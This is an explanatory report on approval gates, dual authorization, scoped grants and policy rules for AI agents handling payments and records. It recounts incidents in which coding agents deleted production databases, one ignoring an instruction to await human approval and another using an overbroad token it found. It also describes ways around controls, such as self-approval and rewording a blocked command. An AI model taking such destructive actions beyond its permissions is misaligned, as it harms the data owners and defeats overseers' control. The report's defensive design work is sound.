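# Human witnessing of high-privilege automated actions: approval gates, scoped grants and policy-as-code in finance and healthcare

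## Privileged actions, approval gates and witnesses

Banks, hospitals and government agencies have long required a second person's consent before certain steps take effect. In a bank, one clerk enters a large transfer and a colleague releases it, which bankers call maker-checker or the four-eyes principle. Security engineers use similar controls for changes to live computer systems. These controls were designed for actions that a person starts, but increasingly an agent starts them. An agent is a software system, usually built on a language model, that chooses and carries out actions through other systems. It may post invoices, update patient records or delete old databases, and the organisation that runs it has to decide which of those actions may take effect before a person has seen them.

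Privileged actions are open only to trusted accounts because they can move money, change protected records, alter access rights or disrupt a system. Nearly all of them are writes, meaning that they change something instead of only reading it. Reads can also do harm, such as when a medical file leaks, but a bad write tends to spread because other people and programs take the altered record as true and act on it. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* that an intruder can change stored information without seeing it, so keeping an agent from reading a file does not by itself stop the agent from damaging it.

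The slowness of human work used to give some protection against errors. A clerk who updates a supplier record every three minutes makes 160 updates in an eight-hour day, and if they are all wrong, somebody will probably notice that day. Software that makes one update a second makes 3,600 in an hour, from one account with the same permissions the clerk had. An accounts team that samples last week's transactions will still find the error, but long after the last update. Speed is only part of the problem. Ordinary payroll software is also fast, but it follows steps that its developers wrote down and a reviewer can inspect once. An agent may choose its next step based on an email it read that morning, so testing it before release reveals less about how it will behave.

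### A supplier's new bank account

In a hypothetical hospital group, the accounts-payable department uses an agent to process invoices. The agent reads an email that gives new bank details for a supplier of surgical equipment. It also has a $240,000 invoice from that supplier, which matches the hospital's order and the goods it received. The agent prepares two writes, first to replace the account number in the supplier's record and then to release the payment. The email alone doesn't establish whether the supplier or a thief wrote it.

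The large payment passes every ordinary check. The supplier is known, the invoice is genuine, the amount is right, and the destination account matches the one on record because the agent changed that record a minute earlier. A manager who sees only large payments would see nothing wrong. A rule based on amounts would never catch the change of bank details, which has no dollar amount. Whoever governs this agent has to decide which of the two actions to stop, or whether to treat them as a single action.

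Stopping a write requires an approval gate, a point where an action waits until the system has recorded a required decision. Engineers usually build the gate from a decision point and an enforcement point. The decision point evaluates the rules and returns an answer, such as "allow", "refuse" or "ask a person". The enforcement point, which here would sit in the payment system, then blocks or releases the action. The gate works only if the agent cannot bypass it. Saltzer and Schroeder called this requirement complete mediation, meaning that the system must check every access to every object for authority. If the agent also has a password to the bank's website, the gate in the hospital's payment system provides very little protection.

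The same paper states the principle of least privilege, under which every program and user works with the smallest set of privileges needed to finish the job, mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error. Many accounts instead have standing access, which is permission that stays in force whether or not anyone is using it. A scoped grant is narrower and limits permission to named actions, resources, amounts and a period of time. The hospital might let its agent pay existing suppliers up to $10,000 each until Friday, and do nothing else. Under that grant, both the new bank details and the $240,000 payment would need a further decision.

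### Initiator, witness, monitor, auditor

"A human in the loop" can mean any of several roles, which protect against different things. The initiator proposes the action. In the hospital, the agent is the initiator, even if a person told it to clear the day's invoices.

A witness is an identified person, other than the initiator, who sees a specific action before it takes effect and whose recorded approval the action requires. A shared mailbox cannot be a witness, because nobody can later establish who gave the approval. A director who approved the purchase of an automated agent has not thereby witnessed the payments it later makes. A financial controller's approval of a payment is no safeguard if someone can change the account number afterwards. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology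 (NIST) in 2020, includes a control that requires irrefutable evidence that an individual, or a process acting for one, performed a given action, which can include an approval. A stricter version, for information that crosses from one security domain to another, requires a check at the moment of release that the reviewer's identity is still tied to exactly the information the reviewer saw.

A monitor watches actions as they happen and can interrupt them. A monitored payment goes through unless the monitor stops it, whereas a payment that needs a witness waits until the witness responds. NIST asks organisations that adopt its monitoring control to look for atypical use of an account, such as activity at odd hours or from unfamiliar places, and to report it to named staff. These signs are less useful for software that runs all night from a data centre, so a hospital monitoring an agent will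 need others, perhaps a sudden run of changes to bank details.

An auditor reviews the log after the action. Saltzer and Schroeder compared this kind of protection to an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy file cabinet: a thief can get at the papers, but will damage the cabinet, and the next legitimate user will notice. They added that computer systems rarely relied on this method, because a clever attacker can repair logical damage and erase the record of it. The value of an audit therefore depends largely on how hard the log is to alter, and NIST warns that privileged users who are being audited may inhibit logging or modify the records. Even with a perfect log, the hospital only learns where its $240,000 went. The US Government Accountability Office's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), the rulebook for managers of federal agencies, gives priority to controls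 that prevent problems.

One person can hold several of these jobs on different days, but nobody may both initiate and witness the same action. Agents make it easy to break this rule by mistake. For example, an accounts clerk might instruct the agent to pay a supplier and then approve the payment it prepares. The log would show two accounts, the clerk's and the agent's, even though the clerk was the only person who exercised any judgement.

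### From two keys to divided duties

The idea behind the witness is older than computing. Saltzer and Schroeder presented it to computer designers as separation of privilege, the principle that a lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one. They credited Roger Needham, a British computer scientist, with pointing out its relevance to computers in 1973. Their examples were the bank safe-deposit box and the nuclear weapon that fires only if two people give the correct command. Once the lock is shut, the owner can give the keys to different holders, and then "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to defeat it. They also imagined a user who wants a file to change only if two users agree. The standard facilities of the time did not allow this, so that user would have to write a set of programs through which all access to the file must pass, which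 is in effect an approval gate.

Saltzer and Schroeder allowed the keyholders to be "distinct programs, organizations, or individuals", so their principle does not by itself require a human. The protection also depends on the keyholders being hard to fool together. If a forged email persuades the agent to change the supplier's account number, and the gate then shows the controller that same email as evidence for the change, the forgery may fool both of them. A telephone call to the number already on file would give the controller a check that doesn't depend on the email.

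Commercial security took the principle further in 1987. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* recounts how, that April, David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney argued that earlier research had served the defence establishment's interest in confidentiality at the expense of integrity. An army worries most about who can read a document, while a company worries more about whether its books are right and whether anyone has been able to falsify them. Their paper based integrity on well-formed transactions, separation of duties and an audit trail, and it drew enough attention to prompt the workshop that October.

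In the Clark-Wilson model, users can change important data only through approved programs, each of which takes the data from one valid state to another, much as double-entry bookkeeping pairs every debit with a credit. The system keeps a list of which users may run which programs on which records. Assigning these permissions to different people enforces separation of duties, which means dividing a task so that no one person can complete and conceal it alone. For example, the employee who sets up suppliers does not also release payments to them. Whoever certifies a program may not run it, and each program records enough detail in an append-only log to reconstruct what happened.

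Fixed assignments are too rigid for some offices. A clerk may reasonably prepare payment vouchers and also issue cheques, as long as the clerk never issues a cheque for a voucher they prepared. The system must record who handled each voucher to enforce this. Nash and Poland, of the British firm Gamma Secure Systems, described a history-dependent rule of this kind from commercial life and showed that the mechanisms in the US Defense Department's criteria for trusted computers could not enforce it on their own. They also examined a widely used product for protecting financial transactions and found that it separated duties under a sensible, well-defined policy but still failed the Clark-Wilson rules. The Clark-Wilson model is probably best used as a list of good questions to ask about a payment system, since a system can miss some of the model's rules and still be sound.

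If the hospital's agent can both change bank details and release payments from a single account, the hospital has given software a combination of powers that it would refuse to any clerk. Splitting the work between two agents formally separates those powers, but it is less clear whether it does so in practice, particularly if both agents run on the same model and read the same email.

### What the NIST controls require

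SP 800-53 contains the most explicit modern statement of the two-key idea, which it calls dual authorization or two-person control. Under this rule, an action runs only if two authorised people approve it. NIST applies the rule in several places, three of which are directly relevant to agents.

AC-3(2) requires organisations that adopt it to enforce dual authorization for privileged commands or other actions that they choose. NIST explains in its commentary that this is meant to reduce insider threats, and suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion harder. It also tells organisations to consider the risk of waiting for approval when public or environmental safety needs an immediate response.

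Under CM-5(4), two qualified people approve and implement changes to selected system components and "system-level information", which includes operating procedures. NIST expects both to have the skill to judge whether a proposed change correctly implements what the organisation approved, and it holds both accountable. For the hospital, this is the control to apply when someone wants to raise the agent's spending limit.

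AU-9(5) requires two approvals to move or delete the audit information the organisation selects, so that neither the agent nor its administrator, acting alone, could remove the record of the changed bank account.

AC-3(2) leaves a blank for each organization to list the privileged commands and "other" actions it covers. STIGViewer's *NIST 800-171 v2*, a copy of a related set of NIST requirements, defines a privileged command as one that a person issues, directly or through a process acting for that person, to control, monitor or administer a system. Under that definition, editing a supplier's bank details is ordinary bookkeeping. The hospital's two writes come under AC-3(2) only if the hospital lists them as "other" actions, which requires it to anticipate the bank-details change.

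NIST's requirement for two authorised individuals also fits agents awkwardly. When a clerk enters a payment and a manager releases it, two people have agreed to it. If an agent enters the payment instead, the manager is a witness, but on a plain reading only half of the dual authorization has been given. The hospital would need a second approver, or a clerk who examines and adopts the agent's proposal before the manager sees it. Approval from another piece of software would not count. Two people can also approve an action without watching it, and a remote approver knows only what the approval screen displays. SPARTA's *AC-3(2)* entry, part of a catalogue of protections for spacecraft, pairs the control with a stricter two-person rule, which requires two authorised people to be present at all times for every action.

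NIST's standard control lists do not include dual authorization. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* sorts systems into low, moderate and high impact by the harm a failure could cause, and gives a starting list of controls for each. Separation of duties is on the moderate and high lists, but AC-3(2) and AU-9(5) are on none, so even a high-impact system can meet its baseline without a second approver for any command. Their absence is not strong evidence against dual authorization, because the baselines do not assume the existence of insider threats, which AC-3(2) is meant to address. NIST expects organisations that face such threats to need additional controls. Each organisation decides whether to add dual authorization, and use of the catalogue is voluntary outside the federal government.

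Guidance written for agents may eventually narrow that choice. NIST is preparing overlays, which are selections of SP 800-53 controls adapted to one kind of system. It renamed the project in October 2026 after an executive order told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* still lists single agents and groups of agents as proposed use cases.

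### Three views of who should decide

One view is that an identified person should see and approve each consequential action, because a person can have information the software lacks, such as the supplier's real telephone number, and can answer for the result. A second view is that the organisation should decide in advance, through scoped grants and policy-as-code, so that a payment to a recently changed account fails unless it meets stated conditions. Policy-as-code means access rules written in a machine-readable language, which staff test and keep under version control and which software enforces. A third view is that an automated reviewer, a model or classifier that approves or blocks another system's proposed action in place of a person, should examine every proposal, because it can read proposals as fast as agents produce them.

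Few organisations will hold only one of these views, and NIST's SP 800-53 combines them. For information leaving a system, it prescribes automatic filters wherever an automatic decision is possible and offers human review where it is not. The disagreement is over how far each method can be relied on. Part of it is legal, since a regulator may already require human involvement. Much of it is about how people behave when they are asked to approve something. A controller who catches a forged email on a quiet Monday may miss it when it is the two-hundredth request of the week, because of approval fatigue, the decline in attention when someone has to approve many mostly harmless actions. Knowing that a named colleague will look may deter a dishonest employee, or the employee may recruit the colleague. Advocates of rules have to show that a rule can pick out the one dangerous change of bank details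 among thousands of harmless edits. All sides have to account for delay, including how often staff will resort to break-glass access, the emergency route that skips normal approval and leaves a log for later review.

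## The case for a second person approving each consequential action

Auditors, payment managers and security engineers ask for a second person for different reasons. Auditors worry about an employee who pays a fictitious supplier and then adjusts the books, while payment managers are more likely to worry about a mistyped account number. Security engineers assume that someone will eventually steal a password or release a program with a bug. All these cases are covered by the rule that no single person, account or program should be able to complete an irreversible action. If the hospital follows this rule, a thief who takes control of the accounts-payable agent can prepare the $240,000 payment but can't send it.

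The case for a second approver is strongest when a mistake would be expensive and irreversible. Suppose a financial controller spends fifteen minutes checking each $240,000 payment, at a cost of $10 in wages, and catches half of the bad ones. The check saves an average of $120,000 per bad payment, so it pays for itself if more than one payment in 12,000 is bad. For $200 payments, the same check is worthwhile only if more than one in ten is bad. The catch rate is an assumption and the calculation leaves out the cost of delay, but the break-even rates are so far apart that better figures would probably not close the gap.

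Few advocates want a witness for every action. Amazon Web Services warns in *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* that sending every agent action to a person produces rubber-stamp approvals. It recommends letting agents read data on their own and requiring stricter approval for financial transactions, deletions and messages to outsiders.

Advocates also argue that a person can refuse a payment for a reason that the people who wrote the rules didn't foresee. For example, the controller may have heard at lunch that the supplier is in a dispute with its bank.

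### Maker-checker payment release

In the banking version, the maker enters the payee, account number, amount and date, and the system holds the payment as pending. The checker logs in from a separate account, opens the payment and releases or rejects it. The maker's account has no permission to release payments the maker entered, and any edit sends the payment back to the start.

Some banks make the checker retype the amount and account number without seeing the maker's entry, and the system compares the two versions. This catches most typing errors, because two people rarely mistype the same digit, but it doesn't catch a forged invoice that both people copy correctly.

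The hospital could keep this arrangement, with the agent as the maker. It would need to apply the arrangement to changes in supplier records as well as payments. The hospital would also need to settle technical questions that a bank's payment software normally handles for its staff, such as exactly what the controller is approving and whether the agent could give the approval itself.

### From the agent's proposal to the bank transfer

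Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, set out most of the properties a sound approval of an agent's action needs. They don't claim to have invented the cryptography, and much of the thinking comes from customer payments and digital signatures. For the hospital's payment, the approval would work as follows.

The agent first fills in a form with fixed fields for the payee, account number, amount and invoice, and the system then freezes it so that nobody can edit it. *Beyond the Black Box* (Thatikonda, 2026) recommends a similar pattern for regulated industries, in which the agent can only submit a structured request. A separate service, the executor, holds the credentials and carries out the request. The frozen form has to include the account number. If it only names the supplier, the payment system will look up the account when it pays, and anyone who edits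 the supplier's record in the meantime can redirect a payment the controller has already approved. The hospital should also freeze the change of bank details and the payment together, so that the controller sees them as one proposal.

Next, the controller has to see what the payment will do, because otherwise they are approving a description that may not match it. The approval screen should draw on the frozen request and the hospital's own records. It might read: "$240,000 to an account added eleven minutes ago. No earlier payments to this account." Most controllers who read that would call to check. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) describes a screen of this kind built into a web browser that an agent operates. The software reads the recipient and amount from the action that is about to run, displays them in a part of the window that web pages can't alter,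 and checks the action again just before it runs.

Even an accurate screen doesn't confirm whose account it is, so the controller also needs to phone the number already on file.

The sources differ on how much of the agent's reasoning to show reviewers. AWS wants them to see the reasoning, the data behind it and the likely consequences, because the action alone doesn't give them enough information to judge it. Kodathala and colleagues allow the agent's explanation only in a box labelled as untrusted. The hospital can do both if the controller can tell which facts came from the payment system and which from the agent.

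The system also has to authenticate the witness, confirming that the controller, and nobody else, is answering. A "yes" in the agent's chat window isn't enough if the agent can write to that window too. In Kodathala and colleagues' design, the witness approves on a phone with a passkey, a cryptographic key held on the device. Kodathala's earlier *aiAuthZ* (2026) requires a signature on every message from a user and rejects messages that fall outside a 300-second window or repeat a one-time value. An email telling the agent that the controller has already approved the payment carries no authority. The benefit of using a separate phone is less clear. In the 2026 experiments, a second device added nothing measurable over a trusted confirmation screen on the agent's own computer. The approvers in those experiments were simulations and language models, though, and a separate device should still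 help if an attacker takes over the whole computer.

The controller's approval then has to apply to this payment and no other. Engineers do this with a hash, a short string that a program computes from a document and that changes if anyone alters the document. The common SHA-256 function produces 256 bits from an input of any length, and its designers meant it to be infeasible to find two inputs with the same result. The steps are:

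1. The system computes h = SHA-256(request) from the frozen request.
2. The controller's device signs h, together with an approval number and an expiry time.
3. Before paying, the executor computes the hash of the request it is about to carry out, and refuses to pay if the result differs from h.

If anyone changes one digit of the account number after the controller signs, the hashes no longer match and the payment stops. Writing the same payment with its fields in a different order would also change the hash, so *ZeroGate* (2026), a design for signed approvals of agents' actions, sorts the field names before hashing.

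An approval without this link may cover only "the agent's current task", and the agent could use it for something else. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten agent runtimes, the software that runs an agent and passes on its commands. In four of the eight runtimes where they could measure this link, the action could still change after approval. European payment rules already require such a link when customers pay remotely. The code that authorises a payment must be tied to the amount and payee, and it becomes invalid if either changes. However, the hash doesn't protect an approver whose screen misdescribes the action, because a passkey device signs whatever it receives without displaying it.

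Approvals should also expire, in this case perhaps after an hour. If the controller confirms the account on Monday and the payment goes out on Thursday, the supplier may have reported a fraud or cancelled the invoice in between. An approval with no expiry gives the system a small amount of standing access. Requests need a time limit as well. When one goes unanswered, AWS advises passing it to another reviewer or falling back to a safe default, typically blocking the action. If the hospital's system instead released the payment when time ran out, money could go out without the controller's approval, and the controller would be a monitor rather than a witness.

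One approval should produce one payment. Suppose the executor sends the $240,000 and loses its connection before the bank confirms. If it tries again, the hospital may pay $480,000. Thatikonda has each request carry an idempotency key, a unique label that lets the receiving system recognise a repeat. The executor must also, in a single indivisible operation, check that the approval is unused and mark it as used. Otherwise two copies that arrive at the same instant could both pass the check.

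Finally, the system records what happened. AWS lists the reviewer's identity, the times of the notification and the response, the operation, the decision and any escalation. The two times can reveal a skipped check, since a controller who approved the payment four seconds after the notification arrived did not wait for a telephone call. The hospital should also keep a copy of what the screen showed, so that it can tell whether the controller was shown false information or ignored accurate information.

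The kind of signature affects how much the record can prove. If the server and the controller share one secret key, the server could have produced the controller's signature. With a passkey, only the controller's device can sign, and an outside auditor can check the signature with a public key. From their reading of the software, Kodathala and colleagues found no approval record of this kind in any of the ten runtimes. A hospital that wants such a record as evidence in a dispute will probably have to build it itself.

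### Quorums, split keys and leftover morphine

Some actions are serious enough to need several approvers. In an M-of-N quorum, an action goes ahead once any M of the N authorised people approve it. AWS offers approval by several reviewers for higher-risk operations and notes that collecting their answers may take a long time.

The list includes extra approvers mainly for availability. If each approver is reachable 90% of the time, two named approvers are both reachable 81% of the time, while at least two out of three are reachable about 97% of the time. The larger group is slightly easier to attack. If a thief has a 1% chance of taking over any one account, the chance of getting two is 1 in 10,000 with two approvers and about 3 in 10,000 with three. Both are far lower than the 1 in 100 chance with a single approver. These figures assume that absences are independent of one another and that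 account takeovers are too, but a single infection on the finance department's network could compromise all three accounts.

A quorum also depends on software to count the approvals, and whoever controls that software can miscount them. Banks avoid this weakness for cryptographic keys through split knowledge, where no one person knows the whole key. Cutting a key in half would be a poor way to do this, because each holder of half a 128-bit key would have only 64 bits left to guess, which is about 18 billion billion times easier than guessing all 128.

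The better method uses exclusive-or, which compares two strings of bits and writes a 1 wherever they differ. For the short key 1011, the first custodian might get the random component 0110, and the second would get 1101, the exclusive-or of the key and that component. Combining the two components the same way gives back 1011. Either component alone is a random string that doesn't help its holder guess the key. The custodians enter their components separately into a tamper-resistant device, which assembles the key internally.

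If both components are needed, losing either one means losing the key. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method that avoids this problem. To share the secret number 7 among three people so that any two can recover it, the owner can draw the line y = 7 + 3x and give each person one of the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two points determine the line, which crosses the vertical axis at the secret, 7. One point isn't enough, because lines through it can cross that axis at any value. For a quorum of M, the method uses a curve of degree M − 1. Real systems do the arithmetic modulo a prime number so that a single share reveals nothing about the secret.

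Split knowledge controls who can bring a key into use, but not what they do with it afterwards. Two custodians who load a payment-signing key in the morning haven't approved any of the payments it signs that day, so the hospital would still need a witness for the $240,000.

Hospitals use a two-person control when disposing of controlled drugs. If a nurse takes out a 10 mg vial of morphine for a patient who needs 4 mg, the nurse has to discard the other 6 mg, and nobody can measure it once it has gone down the drain. A colleague therefore watches the disposal and both sign, often at the electronic cabinet that dispensed the vial. The amounts given and discarded must add up to 10 mg.

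The colleague at the sink has better evidence than a controller at a screen in one respect, because the colleague sees the event directly rather than through software. But a clear liquid in a syringe could be water, and a colleague who signs without watching provides no check. An agent could check that the cabinet's figures add up, but it couldn't tell whether the morphine was poured into the sink or stolen.

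### What makes the second approval independent

A witness's value depends on how often they approve bad actions. If p is the chance that the initiator proposes a bad payment and m is the chance that the witness approves it anyway, the chance of a bad payment going out is p × m. A witness who is right about 99% of all payments may still have an m close to 1 for a particular payment if they rely on the same forged email as the initiator.

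The most basic condition is that people can't approve their own actions. *ContextNest* (2026), a system for governing the documents that agents rely on, forbids reviewers to publish versions they wrote. It enforces this in the interface that every program uses to change a document's status, which is stronger than hiding the "approve" button, since a script or an agent may never use the screen. Comparing account names would still miss a clerk who instructs an agent to make a payment and then approves it. The request should name whoever gave the instruction, so that the system can exclude that person from approving it.

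Independence is also lost when the agent works under its approver's account. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a scientific computing platform where every agent runs with its user's identity and credentials, so the audit trail shows the agent's jobs as the user's own. The platform can prompt that same user to approve or reject a change before the agent makes it. This design is sensible for keeping the agent within the user's privileges and giving the computing centre someone to hold responsible. In an accounts department it would be a serious weakness, because the controller would be approving payments made in their own name, and the log might not show whether the controller or the agent had acted. *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a specification for agents' access to tools, rules this out by requiring that the credentials an agent uses not be sufficient to approve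 a high-risk write.

One of Amazon's cloud services was interrupted in December 2025. The Decoder, relaying a Financial Times report, wrote that Amazon's AI tools had the same permissions as the engineers using them, and that the engineers didn't need a second person's approval. Amazon disputed the report. It blamed a misconfigured role, said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool, and described the effect as extremely limited. But it also made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, so it evidently thought a second person was worth having even if AI was not at fault.

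A witness can have a separate account and a separate phone and still depend entirely on the agent for information. An agent deceived by a forged email may honestly report, "Supplier has updated its bank details, confirmed by email." *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) suggests that reviewers of a system ask whether any operation's authorisation depends on the model being truthful about its intent, and lists this among the questions that most deployments can't yet answer satisfactorily. The hospital should probably also ask whether the approval depends on the agent being correct. Technical separation also can't prevent two people from agreeing to steal together.

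### Knight Capital's eighth server

On 1 August 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of an error that a second technician could have caught. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated and published a detailed account, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight's automated router received customers' orders and sent smaller orders to the market. The firm was adding code for a new programme at the New York Stock Exchange, and this code would replace an old function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had never removed it. In 2005 it had moved the counter Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and it hadn't tested the function since. The new code reused the yes/no setting that had once switched Power Peg on.

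Knight began installing the new code in stages on 27 July. A technician failed to copy it to one of the eight servers. No second technician reviewed the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a review.

When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it received no signal to stop. From 212 customer orders, the router produced over 4 million trades in 154 stocks within about 45 minutes. Knight had bought roughly $3.5 billion of shares by mistake and sold another $3.15 billion that it didn't own. It later paid $12 million to settle the charges, without admitting or denying the findings. According to the SEC (2013), the case was the agency's first enforcement action under its market access rule, which requires brokers to control the risks of their connections to exchanges.

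Knight's router was ordinary software with no language model, but the case answers the common objection that automated systems take too many actions for people to approve. Nobody could have approved millions of orders one by one, but a person could easily have approved the installation they all depended on by opening all eight servers and checking that they held the same code. A reviewer who only read a colleague's note that the installation was complete would have missed the error.

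The Knight case is weaker evidence that the reviewer had to be human. A short script could have compared the eight servers, and would have done so every time. The SEC also criticised Knight for other failures, including the lack of an automatic stop when the firm's positions exceeded its capital limits. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent a group of staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled", and nobody acted on them. Knight hadn't designed those emails as alerts, and trading didn't depend on anyone answering them. A witness is in a stronger position than those staff, because one named person has to respond before the action can go ahead.

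### The deletion at PocketOS

Agents have since caused losses of their own. In July 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that an agent from the software company Replit had deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, wiping out data on more than 1,200 executives. The agent had a text instruction not to proceed without human approval, but did not follow it. An approval gate withholds the credentials the agent would need to act alone, so it doesn't rely on the agent's compliance.

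A case from 2026 is better documented, because both the customer and the hosting company described it. PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, kept its database with the cloud provider Railway. In Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, says that a Cursor coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database and its backups with a single command. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. The outage lasted 30 hours.

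Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent was trying to fix an unrelated problem and decided, without being told to, that deleting a database was a reasonable step. On the user's computer it found an access token, a password for programs, that gave access to everything in the customer's account. Railway's system carried out the command immediately, with no way to undo it. A person who deleted the same data through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to reverse the deletion.

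Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen.

If the deletion had needed a second person's approval, it would have waited, and anyone reviewing it would have had good reason to refuse it. Railway would have had to enforce the approval itself. A confirmation box in the coding tool could have been useless, because the token let its holder send commands directly to Railway. A token limited to a test system would also have protected the production database, without the need for a second person.

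Railway's own remedy was to delay every deletion through its programming interface by 48 hours, during which it can be undone. That works well for a database in daily use, because customers will complain within minutes if it disappears. The hospital could also hold its $240,000 for two days, but the genuine supplier might not notice a missing payment for weeks, so someone would still have to check the new account before the money left.

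## The case for deciding in advance with scoped grants and policy-as-code

A narrower token would have protected PocketOS's database despite the agent's bad decision. People who favour deciding in advance want to handle most privileged actions this way, by limiting permissions to what the task needs and using software to check each request against written rules. The rules also determine which cases a person still decides.

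Limits set in advance are attractive mainly because they work even when nobody recognises the danger. A controller can stop a fraudulent payment only by noticing that something is wrong with it, but a cap of $50,000 a week keeps the weekly loss to that amount whether the cause is a forged email, a software bug or a dishonest clerk. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, applies the same reasoning to passwords. If they never enter the closed environment where an agent runs, nobody can steal them from it, whether the threat is a user, an attacker or the model itself. Anthropic adds that a tight perimeter lets an organisation relax its oversight. It publishes a container for its coding agent, Claude Code, so that the agent can run unattended without approval for each action.

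A rule also produces the same decision from the same facts, regardless of the time or workload. Staff can test it on thousands of past payments before using it to control new ones. Evaluating a rule usually takes milliseconds and costs almost nothing, so the hospital can check payments too small to justify a person's time.

Suppose the hospital's agent proposes 100 writes a day, and 92 of them are small payments to long-standing suppliers. At fifteen minutes each, checking all 100 would take 25 hours of a controller's time. Checking only the other eight would take two hours, so the controller would have time to phone the supplier.

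Software applies a mistaken rule as consistently as a good one, so it can approve thousands of bad payments before anyone notices. The case for rules therefore depends a good deal on how the organisation tests them and who may change them.

### From enforcement point to decision point and back

In the hospital, the enforcement point sits in front of the payment system and holds the credentials that the agent lacks. When the agent asks to pay a supplier $8,000, the request takes this route:

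1. The enforcement point stops the request and identifies the agent from its credentials.
2. It sends the decision point a structured description of the request. In Cedar, a policy language for access decisions, this has four parts: the principal (who is asking), the action, the resource and the context.
3. The decision point gathers any other facts the rules need, such as when the supplier's account number last changed.
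4. It evaluates the rules and returns an answer.
5. The enforcement point makes the payment, refuses it or holds it for a witness, and logs the result.

This arrangement predates agents. *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML)* (2002), from the industry standards body OASIS, includes a numbered diagram of much the same route, with separate sources for facts about the user, the resource and the surroundings. *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026) now standardizes the messages between the two points, so that neither needs to know how the other works inside. A hospital could then keep one set of rules for its payment system and its records system, even if it bought the two systems from different companies.

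Separating the decision point from the enforcement point creates a new way to fail, because the decision point may not respond. The enforcement point then has to refuse or hold the request. If it let payments through during an outage, anyone who could overload the decision point could bypass every rule.

The facts must also come from a source the agent can't influence. If the agent supplies the date of the last account change, a forged email that deceives the agent also deceives the decision point. A rule can also miss an action written in a different form. In an example from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, a rule blocks commands beginning with "git push", which sends code to a shared repository, but doesn't match the same command written as "git -C . push". Anthropic warns that such a rule covers the form the model usually produces and is not a security boundary around the program.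 The hospital can avoid this weakness by enforcing its rule inside the payment system, at the function that changes account numbers, because every change goes through that function.

### Rego, Cedar and XACML obligations

Open Policy Agent is an open-source decision point for many kinds of software, with rules written in a language called Rego. Each rule has a result and a list of conditions, and the result holds only if all the conditions are true. To express "or", the author writes several rules with the same name. If a rule looks up a fact that doesn't exist, the outcome is "undefined" rather than false, and the author can set a default value for that case. Rego can return any structured data, so a policy's result can be "ask a person", with the reasons attached for the controller to read.

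Cedar is narrower because its policies can only permit or forbid, and its engine returns only Allow or Deny. A hospital that used Cedar could get a third answer, that a payment needs a witness, by querying the engine twice. The enforcement point would first check whether the agent may make the payment alone. If the engine returned Deny, the enforcement point would send the request again with the context showing a witness's approval. A second Deny would mean that the payment was forbidden even with a witness.

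Cedar's narrowness makes it easier to analyse. AWS used automated reasoning to prove that the engine denies by default, that a forbid policy always overrides a permit, and that the order of evaluation doesn't affect the result. These proofs cover only the engine, so if a hospital writes a policy that permits the wrong payments, Cedar will allow them. AWS already applies the language to agents in its Bedrock AgentCore service, as *Understanding Cedar policies* describes.

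XACML, the OASIS language, handles conditions on an approval through obligations, which are tasks that the enforcement point must carry out along with the decision. The hospital's decision point could return "permit" with an obligation to obtain a witness's approval first. A draft of version 3.0, quoted in OASIS's *XACML 3.0 Obligations* mailing-list discussion, required an enforcement point to deny access unless it understood and could carry out every obligation. An older payment terminal that did not support witnesses would therefore refuse the payment instead of ignoring the condition. OASIS has also published a method for using obligations to separate duties.

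Raghav, Pandi and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, propose the same structure for company agents. They write the evaluation of a request q under a set of policies Π as

Eval(q, Π) = (d, Γ)

where d is the decision and Γ is the set of obligations, which may include human approval. Replies under the newer Authorization API can carry extra information too. Nordic APIs' *AuthZEN* gives the example of a need for stronger authentication. A hospital that used this field for its witness requirement would be safer sending "deny, witness needed" than "allow, witness needed", because a careless enforcement point might read only the first word.

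### Default deny and the order of precedence

Under default deny, the system refuses any action that no rule permits. If the payment system gains a refund function, the agent can't use it until someone writes a rule permitting it. Under default allow, the agent could use the new function immediately.

Several rules often match one request. Suppose the hospital allows payments of up to $10,000 and requires the agent to ask before it pays an account that changed in the past 30 days. An $8,000 payment to an account that changed this morning matches both rules, and the outcome depends on which takes precedence.

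Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask, then allow, so the payment would wait for a person. Docker's *Permissions*, the manual page for another agent tool, puts allow before ask, so the same two rules would release the payment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, built an enforcement point that always applies the most restrictive matching rule.

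| System | Order of precedence | Request matches both "allow" and "ask" | Request matches no rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | forbid, permit | no "ask" answer exists | deny |
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | deny, ask, allow | ask | depends on the permission mode |
| Docker | deny, allow, ask | allow | depends on the safety mode |
| Yan's enforcement point | most restrictive rule | ask | ask |

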